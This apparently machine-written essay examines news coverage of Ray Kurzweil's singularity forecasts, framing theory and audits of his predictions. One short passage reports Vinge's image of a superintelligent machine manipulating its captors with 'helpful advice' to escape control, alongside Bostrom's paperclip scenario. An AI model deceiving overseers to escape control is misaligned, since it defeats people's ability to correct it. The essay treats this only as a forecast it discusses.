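# Superintelligence in the news: media coverage of AI futurism, from Ray Kurzweil to today, and its effect on public opinion

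## Superintelligence, the singularity and news frames

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual task. News outlets have reported predictions of such a system for decades, often in profiles of a few futurists, people known for their forecasts about technology and society. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built a reading machine for the blind in the 1970s and a music synthesizer in the 1980s. Researchers have studied how journalists cover these predictions, what the public believes about them, and whether the coverage changes those beliefs.

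Superintelligence is distinct from two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the singularity. AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. Some writers require AGI to converse like a person, while others require it to be able to do most paid work, so the same forecast can be right under one definition and wrong under the other. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee.

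### Good and Vinge

The reasoning is older than most of this vocabulary. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Despite this concern about control, he opened the paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

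Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this idea the "singularity." The word came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) instead treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He thought it might come from a computer, a large network, a close link between people and computers, or biology. He based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might not arrive at all. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed,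 the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and progress might stall before closing the gap.

### Kurzweil's argument and dates

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, the dates that most news readers know. In Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), his publisher traces the 2029 forecast to two earlier books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil said in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that he had been "very consistent" about that year.

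Kurzweil bases both dates on the law he sets out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). In his account, people use the best tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, so each stage takes less time than the one before. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people also put more money into it, which increases the rate of growth. Every method eventually reaches its limit. Engineers could shrink vacuum tubes only so far, for instance, but transistors then replaced them and growth continued. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing since the 1890 US census. As evidence, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

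The 2029 forecast covers both hardware and software. Kurzweil estimated that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and told the museum that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by 2019. For the software, he looked to brain scanning, which he believed was improving fast enough for researchers to copy the brain's methods by 2029. His measure of success is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected computers to pass it by the end of the 2020s.

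Kurzweil's route to 2045 is less familiar. AI Impacts reconstructed it from his book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. One year's new hardware will then match the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he projects, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new hardware will have a billion times that capacity, which he calls the singularity.

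Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is much more exact than the reasoning behind it. AI Impacts could not see why the singularity should occur when machines reach a billion times human capacity, rather than when they match it more than a decade earlier. The group also noted that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years, so his argument does not show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

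Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 is also hard to check. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. His descriptions of 2045 vary too. On a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In Penguin's summary of *The Singularity is Nearer*, people connect their brains to AI by 2045 and become a million times more intelligent. A journalist who reports only the year hides the difference between these claims.

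### Why exponential forecasts surprise people

Kurzweil's favourite demonstration of exponential growth compares thirty steps of one, which reach 30, with thirty doublings starting from one, which reach about 1.07 billion. Ten doublings give 1,024 and twenty give a little over a million, so nearly all the growth comes in the last ten doublings, and half of it in the final one.

Suppose a quantity starts at one and doubles twenty times. The last doubling adds about 524,000. Someone who expects each of the next ten steps to add the same amount will predict a total of about 6.3 million, but ten more doublings would produce a total about 170 times larger. Kurzweil calls this habit the "intuitive linear" view and thinks it served people well when they had to guess where a moving animal would be next. He uses the early internet as a historical example. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to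 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million, also three doublings, was hard to miss.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that a particular technology will keep doubling. Kurzweil accepts this, and wrote in 2006 that a trend line is safe to extend only where new methods exist to support it. The arithmetic also does not prove that a billion times more computation gives a billion times more intelligence, and it is unclear what "a billion times more intelligence" would mean.

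### The hopeful version and the warning version

Kurzweil describes the singularity as a merger in which people become part of superintelligence, so he doesn't treat superintelligence as a rival to humanity. He predicts that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will extend human thought, the line between person and machine will disappear, and people will live as long as they want. He expected AI to help solve ageing within five to ten years, according to the key points from his 2024 book that he gave the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service.

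Vinge expected people to lose control of superintelligent machines. He compared such a machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its captors. Over years of its own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for them that also happened to set it free. He also thought building strict rules into the machine would fail, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. He listed human extinction among the possible results. Researchers now call this an existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a more famous illustration, in which a superintelligent machine ordered to collect paperclips turns the world into a paperclip factory without any malice toward people.

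Optimists and pessimists about superintelligence disagree less than they seem to. Event organisers often paired Kurzweil as the optimist with the computer scientist Bill Joy as the pessimist, after Joy argued in *Wired* magazine for giving up certain dangerous technologies. Kurzweil recalled that he usually ended up defending Joy against audiences who doubted that the technologies were possible. In *Life, but not as we know it*, a study of AI in popular culture, Goode (2018) found similar agreement across the wider debate, with both hopeful and fearful prophets treating superintelligence as inevitable. Goode criticises this shared assumption for crowding out questions about who owns and oversees AI systems.

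Neither author is wholly optimistic or pessimistic. Kurzweil warned in 2005 that the singularity would also amplify people's power to act on "destructive inclinations", and Vinge included a paragraph about "benevolent gods". A reporter who interviews either of them therefore has material for two quite different stories.

### How a news frame works

A frame is the selection and emphasis by which a news story defines a problem, names its causes, judges it and suggests a remedy. The communication scholar Robert Entman identified these four functions. *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication* (Brause, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) quotes his description of framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient. What writers omit matters as much as what they include, and they may not be aware of making these choices.

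Good's sentence about the last invention is a small, real example of framing. Vinge quoted it in full, but Kurzweil, who used it to introduce a section in 2005, stopped just before the condition about control. The words he printed are accurate, but they describe only a machine that frees people from having to invent. Vinge's readers also learned that people might fail to control it. The technology site Gizmodo has pointed out that most writers who use the passage leave out the condition, along with the opening line of Good's paper, which is about survival.

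Another communication scholar, Matthew Nisbet, sorted science news into eight common frames, including economic development, scientific uncertainty and public accountability. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* (Frost and Carter, 2020) used his list to classify news about medical AI. The two frames that matter most for superintelligence are social progress, which presents AI as a way to improve human life, and Pandora's box, which presents it as a force that may escape control and bring disaster. Nisbet describes the Pandora's box frame as "a need for precaution or action in face of possible catastrophe", but he also includes a fatalistic form in which nobody can avoid the outcome.

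An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A fictional company, Larkfield, announces that its AI system, Tern, has rewritten part of its own software and now runs 20 percent faster. One reporter writes the story in the social progress frame:

> Patients with rare diseases wait years for treatment because laboratories cannot test ideas fast enough. Larkfield's AI system, Tern, may shorten the wait. The company said on Monday that Tern had rewritten part of its own software and now runs 20 percent faster. "Every hour we save goes to someone who is ill," said the chief scientist, who urged hospitals to share more data with the project.

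Another writes it in the Pandora's box frame:

> An AI system has begun to rewrite itself, and nobody outside the company has checked the result. Larkfield said on Monday that its system, Tern, had rewritten part of its own software and now runs 20 percent faster. Rival firms are racing to do the same. "They are gambling with something they may not be able to stop," said a safety researcher, who called on the government to halt such experiments.

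| Entman's function | Social progress | Pandora's box |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Patients wait too long for treatment | A system changes itself without outside checks |
| Cause | Laboratories cannot test ideas fast enough | Companies are racing one another |
| Judgement | The speed-up is good for sick people | The company is gambling with everyone's safety |
| Remedy | Hospitals should share more data | The government should halt the experiments |

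The central fact is worded almost identically in both. Real articles rarely use only one frame, and Frost and Carter counted an article under every frame that fitted it.

Some of the four functions are also easier to recognise than others. For *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press before and after the launch of ChatGPT* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently coded thirty headlines. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, they scored 0.84 for the problem and 0.79 for the cause, but only 0.68 for the moral judgement and 0.67 for the remedy. The test was small, but it suggests treating counts of judgements and remedies with a little more caution.

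A frame is a property of a text, and finding one does not establish a framing effect, which is a change in the audience's opinion caused by how a writer presents a matter. Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which issues people think about at all. Bucchi and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that agenda-setting affects what people think about, while framing affects how they think about it. The two Tern stories frame self-improving AI differently, but both would move it up a reader's list of concerns about equally. Goode's worry that the singularity competes for attention with other challenges is about agenda-setting, and it would hold even if every article were cheerful.

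### What each kind of evidence can answer

The claim that the news has made people afraid of superintelligence combines separate claims about what articles contain, what people believe, and whether the articles caused those beliefs. Researchers test these claims with different methods.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Close reading of articles | How does this writer present superintelligence, and whom does the writer quote? | Whether the article is typical |
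| Audit of predictions | How many of a forecaster's dated claims came true? | Whether the public believed them |
| Content analysis, which sorts a sample of texts by fixed rules and counts the results | How common is a frame, topic or speaker? | How readers respond |
| Opinion poll | What do people believe at a given moment? | Why they believe it |
| Survey of news use and attitudes | Do people with different news habits hold different views? | Which came first, or whether something else explains both |
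| Survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different material | Does this text change people's answers? | Whether the change lasts outside the survey |

The last two rows are easy to confuse in a headline. Suppose a survey finds that people who read a lot of technology news are more hopeful about AI. The reading may have made them hopeful, hopeful people may seek out technology news, or a well-paid job in software may explain both. A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, can show which changed first, but a third factor may still have caused both. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance alone decides who reads what. It is less realistic, though, because participants read one article once at a researcher's request, while a newspaper reader may have been seeing Kurzweil's predicted dates for twenty years.

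## How newspapers and magazines have covered Kurzweil

Between February 2009 and February 2011, *Rolling Stone*, *Newsweek*, the *New York Times* and *Time* each published a long article about Kurzweil and the singularity. Much of their news came from Kurzweil's own projects. Singularity University, a California school he co-founded to teach executives and students about fast-changing technologies, launched in February 2009. *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him, premiered that April, the same month he published *Transcend*, a guide to staying healthy long enough to see the singularity. He was preparing a promotional tour for the film when the *Times* article appeared in June 2010.

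### Rolling Stone and Newsweek, 2009

Kushner (2009) profiled Kurzweil for *Rolling Stone* in *When Humans & Machines Merge*. The cover line was "The world's scariest techno prophet", but much of the story is about how Kurzweil misses his father, Fredric, a composer who died of a heart attack in 1970 at the age of 58. It begins in Kurzweil's office, which holds a portrait of Fredric and more than 300 cat statues. It ends with Kurzweil imagining that, if technology brought Fredric back, he would first tell him about the synthesizer. The story also covers Kurzweil's familiar forecasts, including robots that copy people's minds in the 2030s and the merger with machines by 2045. Kurzweil, then 61, was taking 150 pills a day to live long enough to see that merger.

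Kushner establishes Kurzweil's authority mainly through his inventions. He mentions the reading machine, Kurzweil's friendship with Stevie Wonder, who advised him on the synthesizer, and the honours Kurzweil received from three presidents. He also reports that Kurzweil expected a computer to become world chess champion by 1998, and that one beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The chess forecast is some evidence that Kurzweil can predict what computers will do, but his inventions are very little evidence about microscopic robots in the brain. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, drew this distinction in the same article. He admired Kurzweil's work on speech recognition and music but had a "wait-and-see reaction" to some of the forecasts, and he saw no direct link between processing power and the ability to simulate a brain.

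The coverage also includes other critics. The biologist Thomas Ray pointed out that Microsoft's engineers were struggling just to keep an operating system from collapsing, and he did not expect them to write an intelligent program. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called the singularity a new religion and also thought software was too bad to bring it about. The philosopher John Searle called it thrilling but "demonstrably bullshit". Most of these critics get only a sentence or two, which is rarely enough to make an argument.

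*Rolling Stone* also took danger more seriously than most later articles did. Kushner describes Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*, Vinge's fear of an arms race that ends with machines in control, and Kurzweil's own estimate that runaway self-copying robots could destroy the Earth's living matter in a couple of months. Most of this concerns nanotechnology, though, so a reader could easily think that superintelligence and swarms of tiny robots are the same danger.

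Three months later, in *I, Robot*, Lyons (2009) reported nearly the same facts in *Newsweek* but judged Kurzweil much more harshly. He repeats the 150 pills, the dead father, Stevie Wonder and the date, and lists four bestsellers and 15 honorary doctorates. He finds Kurzweil "absolutely boring" in person and, after checking some of the old predictions, concludes that many were badly wrong. He cites the biologist P. Z. Myers, who considered the singularity "New Age spiritualism" for geeks, and quotes an anonymous scientist, due to teach at Singularity University, who thought Kurzweil was having a very public midlife crisis.

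Lyons mentions AI risk twice in his *Newsweek* profile. He writes that some futurists expect superhuman computers to treat people as pets or food, and that some leading AI experts at a screening of the documentary thought the world was heading for a dystopia. He doesn't name these experts or give their reasons. He uses them to make Kurzweil look complacent, describing how Kurzweil smiles, dodges the question and starts another monologue.

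Kurzweil complained to *Newsweek* in a letter, which he posted below the article on his own press site. Lyons had written that Kurzweil was "100 percent sure" he would live forever. Kurzweil replied that he had told Lyons the opposite, saying that he thought he had a good chance but could get an untreatable disease tomorrow. The profile supports Kurzweil here, since it describes his plan to have his body frozen in case he dies too soon. He also objected to being shown smiling at danger, and mentioned his work with the US Army on defences against the abuse of biotechnology, which Kushner had described in February.

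Both profiles attribute Kurzweil's forecast to his grief. In terms of Entman's four functions, they give the belief a psychological cause. Readers learn more about why Kurzweil wants the singularity than about whether the trend in computing will produce it. His motives are still relevant to how far readers should trust the date. Some colleagues remarked to *Rolling Stone* that the singularity was due just in time for Kurzweil to live forever. That timing is a good reason to check his calculations closely, but it cannot show that they are wrong.

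### The New York Times feature and its critics

Vance (2010), in *Merely Human?*, wrote more about Kurzweil's wealthy admirers than about Kurzweil himself. The article opens at Singularity University, where Google co-founder Sergey Brin steers a robot with a screen for a head among students on a nine-day, $15,000 course. In this account, Kurzweil's authority comes from his wealthy associates as much as from his inventions. Google had given the school more than $250,000, some of Google's earliest employees had given $100,000 each, and more than 1,600 people had applied for the 40 places on the school's first graduate course.

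Vance quotes three people who reject the idea. Andrew Orlowski, a British journalist, described the singularity as "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship". Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who designed weapons for the US Navy, had counted innovations per head of world population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. William Bainbridge, who had spent two decades evaluating research proposals at the National Science Foundation, said that exponential gains in computing power were not producing exponential results. Bainbridge's objection is the most damaging because he accepts Kurzweil's account of hardware progress but rejects what Kurzweil infers from it.

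The story also has a lot of quiet humor. One lecturer at the school owns a robot that can collect a pizza at the door, but he gets the pizza only about a third of the time. Vance gives runaway AI just part of one sentence and is more interested in inequality, including the prospect of a long-lived, superintelligent class leaving everyone else behind. The story ends with Kurzweil's son saying that people now see his father as "much less weird".

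John Horgan, a science journalist who had debated Kurzweil at a 2008 conference, called the *Times* article an "enormous puff piece" in *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American. Horgan thought the article implied that the singularity deserved respect because smart, successful people believed in it. He wrote that he knew smart, successful Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. This is a fair criticism of how the article uses Google and its founders.

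Horgan was less fair about the critics. Vance had quoted Huebner, Bainbridge and Orlowski in the *Times*, but Horgan mentioned only Huebner, who he thought sounded "as kooky as Kurzweil". Horgan's readers who hadn't seen the *Times* article would have concluded that Vance had found only one eccentric doubter.

Horgan's scientific objection was to Kurzweil's argument that the brain must be much simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome and the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied in *Scientific American* that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent a decade or two finding more complexity. As evidence, he cited other *Times* reporters, who were explaining at about the same time as the business section ran its feature that ten years of work on the human genome had produced few medical benefits. He also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own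 forecasts or was just selling books and supplements, but offered no evidence for that suspicion.

The movement's supporters were fairly pleased with the *Times* feature. The libertarian magazine *Reason*, in *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*, called the two-page feature "fairly respectful". Ismael (2010), writing for Singularity University in *The New York Times explained*, accepted the facts but complained that the narrow focus hid the school's main purpose of using technology on global problems. By then the movement also had its own news outlet, Singularity Hub. Its founder, the former Google employee Keith Kleiner, appears in the *Times* story as an admirer of Kurzweil who had given the school $100,000.

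So readers judged the same article to be a puff piece, fairly respectful and too narrow. Tone is hard to judge by impression alone.

### Time's cover story

In February 2011, *Time* ran "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on the cover of all its editions. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called this the most mainstream endorsement of the singularity so far in popular media. *Time* also told readers on its contents page that "we're fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge", without attributing the claim to anyone.

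The cover also changed Kurzweil's claim, because an editor who wanted a single line joined his most exciting prediction, immortality, to his most exact date, 2045. The New York Review of Books quoted the sentence from his 2005 book that sets the date, in which 2045 marks "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". Lev Grossman's cover story correctly links 2045 to the forecast about machine intelligence and treats immortality as a separate prediction about what biotechnology and nanotechnology will make possible.

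Time's *2045* (2011) opens with a 1965 quiz show on which the teenage Kurzweil played a short piano piece and the panel had to guess that a computer had composed it. Longreads excerpted this passage. The article then credits him with 39 patents, 19 honorary doctorates and a National Medal of Technology, and quotes Bill Gates calling him "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence".

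*Rolling Stone* had already used Gates's compliment, and Vance noted that it often appears on the back flaps of Kurzweil's books. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, a public radio report, a speaker in a clip says Gates called Kurzweil "the best in the world at predicting the future". This wording turns an acquaintance's opinion about one field into a world ranking for predictions of every kind.

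Grossman asked readers to suppress their first reaction. In a passage that Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* reprinted, he wrote that the singularity is no more science fiction than a weather forecast is. The comparison is generous, because weather forecasters can check their predictions every day and learn from thousands of past ones, while nobody can check a prediction for 2045 until that year.

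The article does report objections. Some people consider the singularity a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture, the evangelical belief that God will lift the faithful into heaven, and the biologist Dennis Bray doubted that electronic circuits could copy living cells. Kurzweil replies in *2045* that his critics underestimate exponential growth. That does not answer these critics, who doubt that faster computers will be enough to reproduce a brain. Grossman does not take a side. He writes that Kurzweil's ideas might one day look as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland, but that readers should admire Kurzweil for taking the future seriously.

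Such hedges disappeared when other outlets summarised the story. In The Week, *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced it to five "extreme predictions". *Time* had written that Kurzweil and others take seriously the proposition that many people alive today will become functionally immortal, but the summary said they believe this about people alive in 2045. The Week kept one of the darker possibilities, that the robots will turn on humanity, but presented it as a plot twist from *The Terminator*.

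Two years later, *Time* reused much of the profile in *The next age of reason* (Grossman, 2013), part of a special issue called *Secrets of Genius* that also celebrates Einstein, Beethoven and Steve Jobs. The 2011 story had left open whether Kurzweil is a visionary or puts too much faith in a graph, but including him in this issue presents him as a visionary.

### From eccentric inventor to Google engineer

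In 2007, *Fortune* ran a feature titled "The Smartest (or the Nuttiest) Futurist on Earth". When it interviewed Kurzweil ten years later, he was a director of engineering at Google, and the magazine no longer suggested that he might be nutty. In *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, Lev-Ram (2017) introduced him as a "tech visionary" with a more nuanced view of AI than either Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. The article presented his Google job as his main credential, although *Rolling Stone* had earlier included Google's research director among his doubters.

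The *Fortune* interview includes no outside critic. Kurzweil says that 86 percent of the 147 predictions he made for 2009 came true. Lev-Ram asks for one that did not, but does not ask who scored them. Asked about Musk's warning, Kurzweil says that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI are "potentially existential risks", though he adds that history shows technology helping people more than it hurts them. Lev-Ram then asks about jobs rather than following up on the risks.

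The publicity around *The Singularity is Nearer* in 2024 revived an older subject, Kurzweil's lifespan. At the South by Southwest festival that year, he predicted that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passed. He had made a similar prediction in 2009, when he told Kushner that medicine would reach a "tipping point" in another 15 years, or by 2024, and that he expected to be biologically 40 by then.

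Few journalists who report Kurzweil's new predicted dates look up his earlier ones. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, is an exception. It compares the South by Southwest forecast with the 2009 promise of rejuvenation, and remarks drily that the promise does not seem to have worked out. Kurzweil declined to be interviewed for the book.

### Do the familiar devices recur?

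The five main articles about Kurzweil only partly follow the formula that articles about him are reputed to follow. In that formula, the writer tells a personal story about Kurzweil's pills and dead father, compares the singularity to religion, gives a precise date and quotes a lone sceptic.

| Article | Pills and father | Religious comparison | Gives 2045 | Critics quoted by name | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
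| *Rolling Stone*, 2009 | Both | "Techno Rapture"; a new religion | Yes | Lanier, Ray, Norvig, Searle | Several paragraphs, mostly on nanotechnology |
| *Newsweek*, 2009 | Both | Prophet; "New Age spiritualism" | Yes | Myers | Two short passages |
| *New York Times*, 2010 | Both | "Quasi-religious" | No | Orlowski, Huebner, Bainbridge | Part of one sentence |
| *Time*, 2011 | Both | The Rapture | Yes | Bray | Machines might turn on people |
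| *Fortune*, 2017 | Neither | None | No | None | One direct question |

All four long features tell Kurzweil's personal story, but the short *Fortune* interview does not. The length and type of article may explain this better than the year of publication, since a profile needs a life story and a page of questions and answers does not. Other interviews do include personal details. Vice's *Ray Kurzweil* describes his "almost plastic-looking skin", reports that he takes more than 100 supplements a day, and says he hopes to live to see "his prophecy fulfilled".

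Comparisons to religion are just as common, but they don't always come from opponents. Lanier and Myers mean the comparison as an insult, while Kushner uses it for color. Kushner also reports that Kurzweil played along with it, posing for a photograph in his own book with a sandwich board announcing that the singularity is near.

The 2045 date appears in less of the coverage than its fame suggests. Vance never prints it. He puts the singularity "possibly just a couple decades from now" and later mentions a "techno-utopia of 2030 or so", which is at least ten years earlier than Kurzweil's forecast. *Fortune* gives no date and defines the singularity as the day computers surpass human intelligence, although Kurzweil expects human-level machines long before his singularity. Journalists who do print the year tend to omit his margin of error, and headlines rarely include it. In *Ray Kurzweil*,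 a *New Scientist* interview, Else (2009) began by asking when the singularity would arrive, and Kurzweil answered "By 2045, give or take".

Hardly any of these articles rely on a lone sceptic. *Newsweek* and *Time* come closest, with one named scientist each, but *Newsweek*'s writer is a fierce sceptic himself. The coverage is weak because the critics tend to dismiss the whole idea in a sentence, and reporters seldom put a specific objection, such as Norvig's or Bainbridge's, to Kurzweil and print his answer.

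### "Within 19 years"

On 7 November 2026 the Croatian newspaper *Glas Slavonije* ran a story whose headline means "Darren Orf: People will reach the singularity within 19 years". The prediction was Kurzweil's, not Orf's. Orf, a freelance writer, had described it in an article for the American magazine *Popular Mechanics*, and *Glas Slavonije* published a full translation of that article as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026).

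Kurzweil published his 2045 forecast in 2005 and repeated it in his 2024 book and in an interview with the *Guardian*. *Popular Mechanics* quoted the *Guardian*, and *Glas Slavonije* reprinted *Popular Mechanics*. The only new calculation was the number of years left, counted from 2026. The most recent dated event in the article is from July 2024. An editor can update such a story each year by changing one number, and readers who see only the headline may think it reports a new finding.

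Journalists have also misreported some of Kurzweil's claims. According to Orf, Kurzweil theorised in 1999 that AGI would arrive once a machine could perform a trillion operations per second, which he expected in 2029. But Lyons reported that Kurzweil's estimate for the brain at that time was 20 quadrillion, 20,000 times higher. The fastest supercomputer had passed a quadrillion by 2009, so if a trillion had been enough, AGI should have arrived before the *Newsweek* article was published.

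The only critics in the story are unnamed experts who laughed at Kurzweil in 1999. Orf also cites two Oxford academics, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy and Nick Bostrom, as people who think some kind of merger with machines is inevitable. Orf reduces Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence to a mention of "disturbing" possibilities.

The article ends by saying there is currently no evidence against Kurzweil's timeline. This understates the support for his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, because recent progress is evidence in his favour. But it is too generous to his 2045 forecast, which also depends on microscopic robots in the brain. Progress in language models and mathematics is not much evidence about those.

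### November 2026: has it begun?

Three weeks after the Croatian reprint, Carl Franzen asked a different question, "is The Singularity upon us?", in the second half of his headline for VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Unlike the profiles, which opened with a man, the article opens with results, most of them mathematical, that AI systems had helped produce within ten days. The most famous is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, in a form that a computer can check line by line.

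The summary under the headline answers the question both ways. It says humans are "not yet in a post-human Singularity", because researchers still choose the problems and have to make sense of the answers, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed", but it doesn't identify the threshold. The body of the article makes a narrower claim, that AI combined with automatic proof-checking has changed the pace of discovery, and the events it lists support this well. VentureBeat also distinguishes computer-checked proofs from a new theory of quantum gravity that physicists still dispute, but the headline's phrase "math and science" blurs this distinction.

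The headline's arithmetic is doubtful. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but mathematicians did not work on it continuously for all that time. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks, and the "days" in the headline are the gaps between announcements.

The two November stories use "singularity" to mean different things, so a reader who saw both headlines could reasonably conclude that it was 19 years away and that it had possibly already started. Orf follows Kurzweil and means the merger of people and machines, and nothing that happened in November 2026 was that, or even much like it. VentureBeat's meaning is closer to Good's and Vinge's idea of machines that outthink people.

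### Prophecy and public debate

Journalists mostly use the religious comparison as a joke or an insult. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed it into a theory in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argues that popular books by Kurzweil and like-minded roboticists adopt the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In that tradition, the present world is painfully flawed, a radical transformation is close, and the faithful will receive new, perfect bodies in a new world. He attributes much of the books' appeal to this structure.

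The press coverage closely fits Geraci's pattern. Kurzweil's ageing body and his father's death are the flaws of the present world, 2045 is the day of transformation, and microscopic robots provide the new body and the resurrection. The pattern would also explain why journalists who disagree about Kurzweil choose the same details, since readers already know how to follow these parts of his story. But Geraci's theory is about why the forecast attracts people, and an attractive forecast can still be correct. Kurzweil also offers a measured trend that anyone can check and that could fail, which prophets usually don't.

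Goode is less critical of these stories than of the prophets who tell them. He accepts that vivid tales of immortality or robot rebellion distort the subject, but argues that they can draw citizens into a debate about technology that they might otherwise leave to engineers and companies. On this view, a reader who comes for the cat statues or the plan to revive Fredric Kurzweil may stay for Norvig's doubts about simulating a brain. The argument is weakest in assuming that the coverage will hold readers' attention on the serious questions. *Fortune*'s readers were told that AI could be an existential risk, but one question later they were reading about farm jobs in 1900.

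Close reading can show whether an article gives readers an opening of this kind or closes one. It can also catch a changed quotation or a missing critic, which a count of frames would probably miss. It cannot measure whether readers responded. Vance's feature drew 144 comments on the *New York Times* website, so it started an argument, but the comment count does not show whether any commenters changed their minds, or what the much larger group who read the story without commenting came to believe.

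## How often Kurzweil was right, and how the press reported it

In 2017 Kurzweil quoted *Fortune* an 86 percent success rate, which was his own score for predictions in a book he had published in 1999. Volunteers who later graded predictions from the same book put the rate at 42 percent or lower. Much of the gap comes from how differently he and the volunteers interpreted his sentences.

### Kurzweil's own score

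Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The famous figure of 86 percent combines the entirely and essentially correct predictions (127 of 147). The entirely correct ones alone make up 78 percent.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a couple of years. He argued that the book gave its predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He illustrated this with his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In 2002 the two men put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, Kurzweil wrote, Kapor would win the money, but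 Kurzweil's vision of the future would still be essentially correct. This standard is fair for judging whether such machines are possible, but much less useful to anyone who needs to know when they will arrive. Kurzweil himself writes in the same review that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

The count of 147 predictions is also less reliable than it looks. In January 2010 Kurzweil wrote to the blogger Michael Anissimov that the same book contained 108 predictions, 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, reported this tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) and calculated a score of 94 percent. Nine months after writing to Anissimov, Kurzweil counted 39 more predictions and gave himself a score eight percentage points lower. He must have divided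 up the book's text differently.

Kurzweil marked some of his own predictions generously. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers "on and around their bodies". To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk. He also treated each processor core as a computer, and said that processors with several cores would soon raise the total.

### Newsweek and IEEE Spectrum

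Lyons had already checked some of the predictions for *I, Robot*, his 2009 *Newsweek* profile, and called many of them "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil had expected the late-1990s boom to last through 2009 and beyond, cars to drive themselves using sensors in the highway, and a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. The fastest machine had only just passed one quadrillion. The magazine also ran a sidebar of hits and misses, but Gizmodo's *Can Ray Kurzweil’s Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* could not find it online. Kurzweil later complained that one commentator, evidently Lyons, had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the rest.

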